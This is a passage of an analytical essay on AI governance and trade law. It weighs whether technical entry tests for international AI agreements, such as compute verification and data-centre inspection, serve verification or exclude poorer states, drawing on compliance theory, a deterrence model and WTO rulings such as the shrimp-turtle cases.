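# Technical entry requirements in international agreements: necessary for verification, or a barrier to poorer states?

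## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Some international agreements are open to any state that signs and ratifies them. Others have an entry requirement. Before the existing members admit a state, it must show that it can, for example, keep an inventory of its nuclear material, supervise its banks or punish companies that break the agreed rules. An entry requirement can be a condition on accession (the legal act of joining an existing agreement), on a seat in the body that writes the rules, or on the benefits of membership. Its supporters usually say it is needed for verification, which means checking whether the parties keep the rules. Poor states find such requirements hardest to meet because inspectors, laboratories and working regulators cost money, and governments have argued for decades over whether the requirements are necessary.

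Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow down, or "pace", the most advanced ("frontier") AI, but he warned: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Researchers who design verification schemes, by contrast, hold that states will not restrain themselves unless they can check on each other.

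No AI agreement in force requires a state to pass a verification test before joining. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging governments to agree on common methods for verifying AI risks and to work toward a multilateral framework. Part of the dispute is therefore about proposals, and both sides rely heavily on comparisons with older agreements. Dar, too, was speaking about restrictions on AI development in general, not a particular membership test.

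The AI proposal that comes closest to an entry test is *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or AI projects. The organization would check whether a jurisdiction's regulatory regime meets international standards, an approach that GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* traces to the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. States could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

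### The two positions

The case against entry requirements starts from the concentration of computing hardware in a few countries. Developers train large AI models on clusters of GPUs, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 data that put roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. The states with the hardware also have most of the specialists, so any test of technical capacity they write will be one they already pass. A state that fails has no vote in the body that could change the test, though the technology still affects it. In the speech covered by Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or capitals cannot decide alone how to manage them. Gomes also warns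 that unless developing countries get institutions and money of their own, controls built into chips could leave them with verification infrastructure they "can use but cannot govern". On this view, a safety agenda can exclude countries even if every technical statement in it is true.

Defenders of technical entry requirements start from the risks of restraint that other states do not match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage and, for some dangers, make nobody much safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates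 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If so, a member whose compliance nobody can check weakens the agreement. Even an honest government cannot make a reliable declaration if it does not know what the data centres on its territory are doing, and developers who want to escape the rules could move there. Admitting such a state could even make things worse, because the draft treaty lets only parties own or operate the AI chips that need international supervision, and membership would give the state that right. Defenders can add that the excluded states would suffer along with everyone else if the agreement failed.

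These positions are less opposed than they sound in a debate. Gomes wants verification, and proposes regional authorities and shared expertise so that small countries need not each build all of it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power. The disagreement is over whether every member must be ready for inspection on the day it joins, and whether it must get ready with its own staff and money. Neither requirement follows simply because an agreement works only if inspectors can check every member.

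### How verification works

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. People can disagree about how much confidence is enough, and much of the dispute over entry requirements is about this. Verification has four broad stages: declaration, access, analysis and judgement. AI proposals draw on nuclear inspection more often than any other example.

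A state first declares what it has, and inspectors then test that declaration. In the nuclear case, according to Gomes, the state must account for all the nuclear material on its territory, including quantities and movements. An AI agreement might require a list of large data centres and the training runs inside them.

Inspectors then need access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, sends them on routine visits. How often they come depends on the type of facility, the amount of material in it and the amount passing through. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened something. The agency can also ask for a special inspection when it finds its information insufficient. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for more abrupt inspections for AI. Once the governing council calls a challenge inspection of a suspected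 site, the state must open the site within 24 hours to a team that both that state and its accuser have approved.

Analysis means comparing the declaration with what the inspectors found. If a plant reports a certain quantity of uranium, the measurements should add up to it. But a state that cheats will leave the cheating out of its declaration, and checking declared sites will not reveal undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore give AI verifiers two tasks: establishing that declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips running together for months) comply with the rules, and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. Records and visits can do much to verify declared uses. Finding hidden data centres requires other means, including whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies, and states differ greatly in their intelligence capabilities.

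Finally, somebody has to judge whether a discrepancy comes from a violation, a clerical error or a broken meter. In the nuclear system, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the governing council decides whether a state has broken the agreement and can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

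Weak capacity can also harm a state when others judge its compliance. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption makes sense, because otherwise a state could hide a violation by refusing inspection. But a government with no register of its data centres and no legal power to enter private ones will also fail to produce what inspectors ask for, and they may mistake its inability for refusal. Entry requirements may therefore protect a poorly equipped state from accusations it could not answer, an argument critics do not often consider. The same risk is at least as good a reason to help that state build its capacity before it joins.

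### What a state must be able to do

People who speak of a state's "verification capacity" tend to run together three abilities that differ a good deal in cost.

The ability to be checked is mostly administrative. A state needs officials who can compile a truthful declaration, a law that lets inspectors into private premises, and somebody to receive them. The amount of work depends on what there is to inspect. According to a 2024 count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries had regions offering GPUs. The count leaves out private and military sites, but it suggests that many governments would have little or nothing to declare. Inspectors can bring the complex equipment with them. Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet work.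 So a state may be able to make itself checkable with a statute and a small office, if it is willing to admit foreign inspectors.

Checking others is far more expensive. It takes trained inspectors, analysts who can follow the technical results, and in the hard cases satellites and spies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on their existing intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body would give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered. Other parties would use whatever means they have. A state without such means has to rely on its neighbours' word or on pooled inspection, in which a shared international body inspects for all members. That dependence is a real disadvantage, but it falls on the state itself. Whether the other members can trust Ghana, for example, depends on whether someone can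 check Ghana, not on whether Ghana can inspect Chinese data centres.

Domestic enforcement is the ability to make companies and individuals obey. The draft treaty would have each party create or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, penalises those who violate the ban, and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. These tasks are not much like treaty inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that domestic regulators and international verification bodies need substantially different things from technical controls. A regulator deals with companies that it can license, fine or close, while an inspector deals with a government that may be helping a company hide its activities.

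In practice, a state may need some of these abilities but not others. A host state is one with the regulated activity on its territory. If its only large data centre belongs to a foreign company, it needs inspectable records and a regulator that the company cannot ignore, but it has no evident need for satellites. A requirement for "adequate verification capacity" would not distinguish between these abilities, and could exclude the state for lacking one it does not need.

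### What a requirement can close off

A technical requirement may stop a state from joining an agreement, from sitting on the body that writes the rules, or from receiving the benefits, which may be technology, market access or technical help. The jurisdictional certification plan restricts benefits by penalizing uncertified countries with the loss of buyers for their goods.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a state can join without any technical capacity but have little say over the rules. A small country with no AI industry could join because the article that sets up the coalition makes every party a member and imposes no test of capacity. It could then run AI chips under supervision, which the draft denies to non-members, and it would not have to pay toward the regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council fund. But that council consists at first of only the United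 States and China, and amendments take effect when its members agree. The small country could send recommendations, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

Much of the public argument is confused because one side defends the rules for joining an agreement while the other objects to who gets to make the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN General Assembly that every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules, and allowing any state to join does not answer that objection. But a complaint about who sits on the council is not, by itself, a reason to admit a state whose data centres nobody can inspect.

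If non-members cannot buy chips, a membership test also determines who can have the technology at all. It therefore needs a stronger justification than a test for joining a forum that only exchanges information.

### What "disguised" adds

A requirement is exclusionary if some states fail it. A defender can admit this without conceding anything, since any requirement with content will exclude somebody. Calling the requirement a disguised barrier adds the claim that its drafters present it as technical and that it is not needed for the purpose they give.

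Suppose an agreement requires every applicant to run its own laboratory for examining AI chips, so that members can be sure nobody is training forbidden systems in secret. A poor state with one modest data centre has no such laboratory and stays out. To check that state, inspectors must be able to enter the data centre, take what they need and have it examined at a competent laboratory, which members could share. Unless the drafters can say what a national laboratory adds, the requirement is a disguised barrier. If the applicant instead hosts several of the world's largest data centres, the agreement might require it to have a regulator able to watch them between inspections. This requirement also excludes states that cannot afford it, but such a regulator would plainly be of some use in detecting secret training. Whether a requirement is a disguised barrier thus depends on its stated purpose,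 the activity it covers and sometimes which state is applying.

Exclusion can also be open. Scher and colleagues give political and practical reasons, rather than a technical standard, for the two seats on their council: decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes. Many governments at the UN would probably find this unjust or unwise, but the reasons are explicit.

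Intent to exclude is hard to prove. A treaty's text comes from many officials in many governments, some worried about safety, some about market share, and some about both. Few will put in writing that the safety argument also served their commercial interests. Two governments may also vote for the same clause, one because it wants verification and the other because it wants to keep competitors out. A scheme's effects do not prove intent either, because an honest scheme can concentrate power as a side effect, a risk Baker and colleagues warn about.

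Other evidence can be used in place of intent. The most useful is whether a less restrictive arrangement, such as pooled inspection or a later starting date, would have served the stated purpose about as well, and whether the drafters gave a reason for rejecting it. It also helps to know whether existing members meet the standard themselves and whether they have waived it for an ally. A requirement fits its purpose badly if it applies equally to a state with fifty data centres and a state with none, or if it becomes stricter whenever outsiders are about to meet it. If rich members say that capacity is essential, it also matters whether they have paid for anyone to acquire it. This evidence helps show whether the agreement needs the requirement, but not what the drafters privately wanted. A requirement may well be needed even if some drafters were also glad to see a competitor kept out.

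## Theory: when an entry requirement helps an agreement and when it only excludes

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s over whether an international agreement works better with a few committed members or with many. They were writing about tariffs, pollution and weapons, and gave little attention to what poor states can afford. The debate is still relevant to entry requirements because each side makes assumptions about what an agreement loses by admitting a weak member and by refusing one.

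### The case for a small, demanding membership

By the early 1990s several scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one, and had concluded that punishment matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in a district that has cut them play no more wrong notes than elsewhere, when those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

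A deep treaty makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In the article's illustrative model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for some number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37%. The penalty must at least offset what the cheating state gains, but it need not match the harm to the victim.

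Governments often prefer penalties weaker than that. A leader who may one day need to protect a struggling industry wants to be able to break the rules occasionally without a severe penalty. Downs and colleagues therefore suggest admitting only states that will not have to break the rules very often. Such members could set a stricter standard and enforce it, and the gain might exceed what the agreement loses by leaving the others out. But Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between depth and a wide membership.

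In a second paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) consider the order in which states join, treating admission standards and the speed of entry as choices for the founders. Their model ranks states from most to least cooperative and has the members vote on a single policy for all of them. With eleven states and simple majority voting, the sixth state's preferred policy wins if all join. If only the five most cooperative join, the third state's considerably stricter policy wins. The model therefore suggests founding an agreement with the most cooperative states and admitting others as they become more cooperative.

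This does not fully justify technical entry requirements, because in the models states are selected for their willingness to cooperate, and a well-equipped government may be unwilling. A test of technical capacity would have admitted all the governments in Downs and colleagues' own examples of violations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both navies had enough competent officials. In international fisheries, the principal violators were often rich states that could have paid to monitor their catches but saw no advantage in doing so.

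### Members with different duties

The voting model also depends on every member having the same policy. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the conflict between breadth and depth can disappear once members may accept different limits. In one of Gilligan's examples, five states pollute a common environment. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty, which takes effect only if every invited state accepts it.

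| Emissions | All five join | Fifth state excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The reluctant state gets easy terms and still cuts its emissions by a third. The others benefit from that cut, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts in exchange. If the fifth state is excluded, the three other willing states agree to smaller cuts. The fifth state also benefits from being excluded, since it can pollute as before and still gain from whatever the others achieve.

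An AI agreement could likewise impose full duties on a host state and very few on a government with nothing to declare. It could then include both without lowering the host state's standard.

Gilligan's pollution example leaves out one limit on giving members different duties. In the model, each state controls its own emissions, and strict rules in one country do not push polluters into another. AI developers, however, can move to the member with the loosest ban or rent computing power there. Members could therefore differ in how much they report, what they pay and when their duties begin, but a ban would have to bind all of them equally.

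Gilligan acknowledges other restrictions in the model. It requires unanimity among the invited states, which removes the temptation to stay out and let others do the work. It also assumes complete information, and the proposer offers each state terms good enough to keep it compliant, so hidden violations, the main worry in AI verification, cannot occur. Gilligan does not claim that the model's bargaining process is typical of real negotiations.

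A trade-off might also appear after an agreement has started. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, points out that an agreement can start with many members without losing depth and still become less effective as more join. The study looks at trade because members there decide by consensus, so any newcomer can hold up a decision. This is a reason to be careful about giving every member a veto, but much less of a reason to refuse a state membership. A founder who uses it to justify a refusal should say openly that the worry is about votes.

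### States that would comply if they could

Chayes and Chayes (1993), whose view Downs and colleagues were attacking, hold in *On Compliance* that governments seldom violate a treaty on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time. They argue that punishment does little good when a government lacks the means, and they recommend technical and financial help, with transition periods for states that need them.

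In discussing capacity, they distinguish promises a government can keep through its own restraint from promises that require it to change how others behave. Entry tests tend to blur this distinction. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments conduct such tests. But to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, a government has to change how power stations and motorists behave, which takes legislation, detailed regulations, scientific judgement and money. An AI agreement would contain both kinds of promise. A government can refrain from training a forbidden system itself at almost no cost, but it needs a regulator to police private data centres.

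Rich states have also failed to control exports. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found that its secret nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in several countries, including the United States and West Germany. Those two governments were as willing and able to control exports as any. A capacity test can therefore reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it, and members that have passed should expect inspection like everyone else.

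Chayes and Chayes also argue that an agreement needs an acceptable level of compliance, not perfect compliance. Most American communities seem content when motorway traffic runs about ten miles an hour over the limit. Members of an agreement often forgive a late report in the same way, but they are stricter when their security depends on each other's conduct. The argument is therefore weaker for the most dangerous uses of AI. If one undetected violation could do irreparable harm, the other members cannot wait several years for a state's new regulator to become effective. They could still admit the state at once and withhold the dangerous technology until its regulator worked.

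The evidence for the capacity explanation is mixed. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that their argument assumes states generally tend to comply, and that nobody can verify this assumption. Downs and colleagues found that domestic interest groups explained violations of the postwar trade rules far better than weak administration did. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an air-pollution agreement whose parties are mostly European, greater political capacity had no positive effect on compliance. But those parties are fairly prosperous, so this result is weak evidence about states with hardly any regulators. Several agreements have admitted such states first and helped them afterwards.

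### Who finds the violations

Under both schools' theories, someone has to notice when a state breaks the rules, but it need not be that state's own officials. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) explains who will notice by asking whether the victims of a violation can easily detect it and whether their governments want to protect them. An exporter shut out of a foreign market knows immediately and complains to its government, which can bring a case, so the trade system needs no inspectors of its own. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened to them, but the government that should speak for them is often the abuser, so private organisations have to publicise the facts.

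In arms agreements, the victims of a violation are other states, which have good reason to want information about it but see no sign of a secret weapons programme until late. Dai argues that states in this position must either watch each other or pay a common body to do it, and that the common body becomes more efficient as membership grows. A forbidden AI training run is a similar case, because its potential victims include every other government and it looks much like permitted computing from outside. On Dai's reasoning, pooled inspection is the natural arrangement for a large AI agreement, and requiring each member to have its own means of checking the others would make states pay many times for the same information.

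Someone must still pay for the inspectors, and every member would prefer that others did. Dai notes that a few states with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to bear the whole cost. This lets poor states join without paying, but it could also let the paying states decide which members the inspectors visit most. Dai explains why monitoring takes the forms it does, but does not claim that those forms catch every violation.

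### Why a signature proves little

The arguments so far concern what works for the agreement as a whole. Critics of entry requirements ask who chose the agreement, and what happens to a state that would have preferred no agreement.

A state may voluntarily accept an agreement's entry conditions even if it expects to be worse off than before the agreement existed, so defenders of those conditions cannot infer from its membership that it expects to gain. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber argues that many developing countries joined trade blocs in the 1990s because they feared being left behind while their neighbours went ahead. *Ruling the World* (2000) contains Gruber's more general argument that a few states that can gain by cooperating on their own may, by doing so, remove the status quo as an option for everyone else. Suppose a government values the status quo at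 5, membership at 3, and exclusion at 1. Once the status quo is no longer available, the government will apply to join, but its signature will show only that it prefers membership to exclusion.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation for their growing number and strength. Gruber's argument shows that a state's consent to join is poor evidence that it benefits. It cannot show that the club's rules are unnecessary, since a rule that leaves an outsider worse off than before may still prevent a disaster. The argument also applies only where the founders can go ahead alone. If an AI agreement would fail without the states that host large data centres, those states can bargain over the entry terms.

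Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) explains where the founders are likely to write the rules. Drezner defines the great powers in regulation as the governments with the largest markets. When they agree with each other but not with most other states, they tend to avoid universal bodies, set the rules in a small one, and use access to their markets to spread them. Drezner calls the results club standards. When the great powers disagree among themselves, the result is rival standards or standards that nobody enforces. The theory is more useful for predicting the forum than for judging the rule, because a small group may negotiate alone either to protect a self-serving standard or because two hundred governments could not have finished a difficult technical text. For AI, the prediction of club standards also depends on Washington and Beijing first reaching some agreement.

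Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) argues that rich countries now urge poor ones to adopt institutions that they themselves acquired late. Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer than India in the 1990s, Chang observes, yet it had no universal suffrage, income tax or professional civil service. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and did without one for over forty years. This history undermines any claim that a country must have these institutions before it can develop. It is a weaker argument against a verification requirement, because the purpose of that requirement is to reassure other states. A country with a hundred thousand AI chips may need a regulator for dangerous technology today even though Victorian Britain had none. But Chang's dates also show how long institutions take to build, so a requirement that a state must meet within two years may in practice exclude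 it.

The oldest precedent for entry requirements is also the most awkward for their defenders. Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984) describes how European governments in the nineteenth century decided which countries counted as full members of the international order. A candidate needed courts and published laws that protected foreigners, a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and permanent diplomatic missions. It also had to give up customs that Europeans found barbarous. Until it qualified, Europeans living there were subject to their own consuls' courts. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models, and the consular courts there ended only in 1899.

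Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), goes further, arguing that European lawyers built the idea of sovereignty itself around this exclusion. They held that non-European rulers lacked the standing of sovereigns, but treated them as competent to sign away their territory. A modern agreement may follow the same pattern if its members treat a government as capable of accepting inspection but not of discussing the rules.

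Gong and Anghie show that an admission test can sound administrative and still serve domination, particularly when the same states set the test and judge the results, but they do not show that every later test does so. The nineteenth-century standard judged whole societies, and an applicant could never be sure it had done enough. Anyone, including the applicant, can check whether a state has met a requirement to list all AI chips above a certain number. A requirement for "adequate national governance of AI" would be much closer to the nineteenth-century standard.

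### A worked example

A simple model can help show when an entry test would improve security. Suppose a government is considering secretly violating an agreement. It gains G if the violation goes undetected and loses L if it is detected, and the probability of detection is p. Its expected gain is (1 − p) × G and its expected loss is p × L. The risk of detection deters the government when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L).

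Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected (G) and loses 40 if it is caught (L). It then expects to gain from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 10/50, or 0.2. The state has no inspectorate of its own, and the chance of detection is only 0.05. Its expected gain from cheating is 9.5 and its expected loss is 2, so it cheats. A test of national capacity would exclude it, which looks prudent on these figures.

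If the state joins an agreement with pooled inspection, p rises to 0.4. The expected gain from cheating falls to 6 and the expected loss rises to 16, so the state no longer benefits from cheating, even though it has acquired no inspectors of its own. If the members had turned it away, they would have had no right to inspect it, p would have stayed at 0.05, and the state could have carried out the forbidden activity without breaking a promise. Exclusion in this case makes everyone less safe, provided the state could carry out that activity without the members' help.

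The result changes if membership brings advanced chips. A secret project could achieve far more with them, so let G rise to 60. The threshold becomes 60/100, or 0.6, and pooled inspection at 0.4 is no longer enough, because the state can expect to gain 36 by cheating and lose 16. A further requirement, such as permanent monitoring equipment or a regulator whose records outsiders can check, now serves a purpose if it would bring p above 0.6.

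At a detection rate of 0.4, they could also deter the state by setting the penalty above 90, or by delivering few enough chips to keep G below about 27. The case for a test therefore depends on what membership gives access to, and the natural time to apply the test is when the chips are delivered. A state could join, accept inspectors and attend meetings long before it qualified for the chips. Gruber's argument complicates this, because the states that write the test may also decide that only members can get chips.

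The example also shows that a test should measure whether a state's capacity produces something outsiders can use. Capacity raises p only when it does, because a government that cheats is unlikely to let its own inspectors report it.

The same calculation can include the risk that inspectors mistake bad records for cheating. If they accuse an innocent state with probability q, and it then suffers the same loss L, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to (G + q × L)/(G + L). In the first case, G was 10, L was 40 and pooled detection was 0.4. If q is 0.1, the threshold is 0.28 and deterrence still works. If the state's records are so poor that q is 0.3, the threshold is 0.44 and deterrence fails, because the state stands a fair chance of being punished even if it complies. An accurate register is therefore worth requiring even of a state with modest facilities.

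### What the models cannot show

Nobody knows the real values of G, L or p for any government, and small changes in them can reverse the recommendation. Downs and colleagues concede that states' gains from different outcomes are notoriously hard to observe. With pooled detection at 0.4, the recommendation is to let the state have its chips if G is 25 but to require a further test if G is 30. No intelligence agency could tell those two values apart, so a delegation that wants to keep an applicant out need only assert that the temptation is large.

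The calculation also treats a state as one person making one decision. If a company trains a forbidden system without its government's knowledge, a heavier penalty on the government doesn't deter the company, though it may persuade the government to watch its companies more closely. The average gain or loss is also a poor guide if a single successful violation could be catastrophic. Members might then reject an applicant that was very probably honest, and they would have to apply the same caution to themselves.

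Finally, L is a punishment that the other members promise, and they may not carry it out when the violator is a powerful ally. No formula can determine the effect of resentment either. A state that had no part in writing the rules may cooperate grudgingly with inspectors or look for suppliers elsewhere, and either would lower the detection rate below what the members assumed when they designed the test.

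## Trade-law rulings: how judges tell a disguised restriction from a real standard

"Disguised restriction" is a legal term in trade law, and judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had to decide which rules it covers. The disputes are much like the one over entry requirements. A rich country makes access to its market depend on a technical condition, exporters in poorer countries cannot meet it, and their governments call the stated purpose a pretext. Because intent was hard to prove, the judges mostly looked at how the rule worked and what the government could have done instead.

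### What the treaties say

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, forbids most bans on imports from other members. Its Article XX lists purposes for which a member may still restrict trade, such as protecting human health or conserving natural resources that can run out. Under the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, a government must not apply any such measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or to "a disguised restriction on international trade".

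The first American draft, in 1946, contained no such condition. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg objected that governments often misused animal and plant health rules to protect their own producers, and Britain proposed wording close to the present text. *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body, recounts this history. The judges ask first whether a measure fits one of the listed purposes, and then whether the government has applied it fairly. The United States had argued that a genuine conservation goal could itself justify treating countries differently. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a good purpose satisfies only the first test. Answering every objection to an AI entry requirement by citing the dangers of AI repeats the argument that the United States lost.

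The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) covers food safety and animal and plant disease. Article 2.3 repeats the two prohibitions in the chapeau. Article 5.5 also requires members to avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection they demand in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction. Australia lost a case on this point in 1998 because it had banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases while admitting bait herring and live ornamental fish that were at least as risky.

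Two other articles are directly relevant to verification. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept a foreign system that differs from its own if the exporter objectively demonstrates that the system gives the required protection. The exporter must also let the importer inspect. Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than necessary. A complainant must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the importer's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. Because the importer chooses that level, few alternatives qualify if it tolerates almost no risk. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has a similar rule for product standards in general.

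The provisions on developing countries are much weaker. Members "should" give them longer to comply, but only where the level of protection allows requirements to be phased in. If an exporter needs substantial investment to meet a requirement, the importing country must "consider" providing technical assistance, but it can refuse after considering the request and still comply. The least-developed countries could delay most of their duties for five years, until 2000. Other developing countries could delay for two years, and only if they lacked expertise, infrastructure or resources.

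### The shrimp case

Sea turtles get caught in the nets of shrimp trawlers and drown. A turtle excluder device is a grid fitted inside the net that lets shrimp through and steers turtles out of an opening. The United States issued rules in 1987 that required its own trawlers to use the devices or shorten their tows in certain areas. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that might harm turtles.

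The ban did not apply to countries that the US government certified. A country qualified easily if it had no turtles in its waters or caught shrimp only by traditional methods. Any other country needed a programme comparable to the American one, a "credible enforcement effort" and a comparable rate of accidental turtle capture. The United States certified governments rather than individual boats. It examined whether they could enforce a rule on private businesses, much as the proposed International AI Organization would examine AI regulators.

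At first the State Department applied the ban to only fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. On 29 December 1995 an American court ordered it to extend the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. The department published the new guidelines on 19 April, twelve days before they took effect. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

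The Appellate Body accepted most of the American case on substance. Nobody disputed that trawling killed many turtles, and the experts agreed that excluder devices worked when properly installed. The law exempted shrimp whose capture posed no danger to turtles, and American trawlers had to obey similar rules. But the judges unanimously found, for several reasons, that the United States had applied the law unfairly.

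One problem was that officials applied the statute too rigidly. It required a "comparable" programme, but in practice they looked only for a law requiring excluder devices, with the same few exceptions that American boats had. They gave no weight to other measures a country took to protect turtles. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States was demanding "essentially the same" programme as its own, regardless of conditions in other countries. A government may impose a single standard on its own citizens, but it may not use an embargo to impose that standard on other members without considering whether it suits their conditions. Treating countries alike can therefore be discrimination when their circumstances differ.

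The United States also refused shrimp caught with approved turtle excluder devices if the boat had fished in the waters of an uncertified country, even though such a catch was as safe for turtles as an American one. The judges found the refusal hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and took it as a sign that the measure was more about getting other governments to copy American regulation.

The United States also treated countries differently. It gave fourteen countries near it three years to comply and the rest four months. The State Department had put far more effort into helping the fourteen adopt the devices. It had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but proposed nothing similar to the four complainants until after the ban applied to them. The United States justified the shorter deadline by saying that the technology had improved in the meantime. The judges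 replied that even with better devices, a government still had to pass a law, set up enforcement and equip hundreds or thousands of boats. India estimated that it had 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States was responsible for the deadline even though its own court had set it, because a state answers for its courts as well as its ministries.

Finally, the procedure was poor. An applicant had no formal chance to answer arguments against it. A government that failed received no notice or reasons and could not appeal. It learned of the decision by finding its name missing from a published list. The unsuccessful applicants included Pakistan and Tunisia, but also Australia, which had the means to regulate trawlers.

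The Appellate Body found both arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, so it did not decide whether the measure was also a disguised restriction. The case therefore does not prove that Washington was secretly protecting its own fishermen. The judges relied on the cumulative effect of the differences in treatment, so a rule with only one of these defects might have survived.

### The revised rule

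The United States kept the law and the ban but rewrote the guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify without excluder devices if it showed that its own programme was "comparable in effectiveness". Officials had to take account of differences in fishing conditions and other measures to protect turtles, such as guarding nesting beaches. If a country seemed likely to fail, they had to explain why, suggest remedies and consider any further information it sent.

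Malaysia challenged the new version and lost. In the WTO's second report on *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001), the Appellate Body held that requiring comparable effectiveness leaves an exporter enough room to design a programme for its own waters. Malaysia objected that the guidelines did not specifically address its conditions, such as turtles dying in nets set for fish rather than shrimp. The judges replied that a rule must be flexible enough to take account of any country's conditions, but need not list them all in advance. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so nobody could know how the United States would have treated it.

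Malaysia also argued that the United States had to conclude a treaty before imposing a ban. The Appellate Body required only a serious effort to negotiate, comparable to the effort made in the Americas, because requiring a treaty would let any negotiating partner veto the measure by refusing to sign. By then, American officials had circulated proposals, attended conferences in Sabah and Perth, and helped pay for regional talks, which produced a memorandum on turtle conservation in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. The ban remained lawful as long as such efforts continued.

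The complaining countries won flexibility, explanations and a negotiation, though this was less than had seemed likely after the 1998 ruling. The United States still decided how much protection turtles needed and whether a foreign programme provided it. Malaysia called this unilateral, and the judges more or less agreed, but they said that many of the measures Article XX permits are unilateral. The rulings therefore do a lot to help a state get a fair examination, but give it very little say in what the examination requires.

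### Gasoline and tyres

An earlier case dealt with verification. In the 1990s the United States judged the cleanliness of gasoline against a baseline. Most domestic refiners could use the quality of their own gasoline in 1990, while foreign refiners had to meet a sometimes stricter average fixed by law. Venezuela and Brazil complained, and the American government replied that it could not reliably check records or enforce its rules at refineries abroad.

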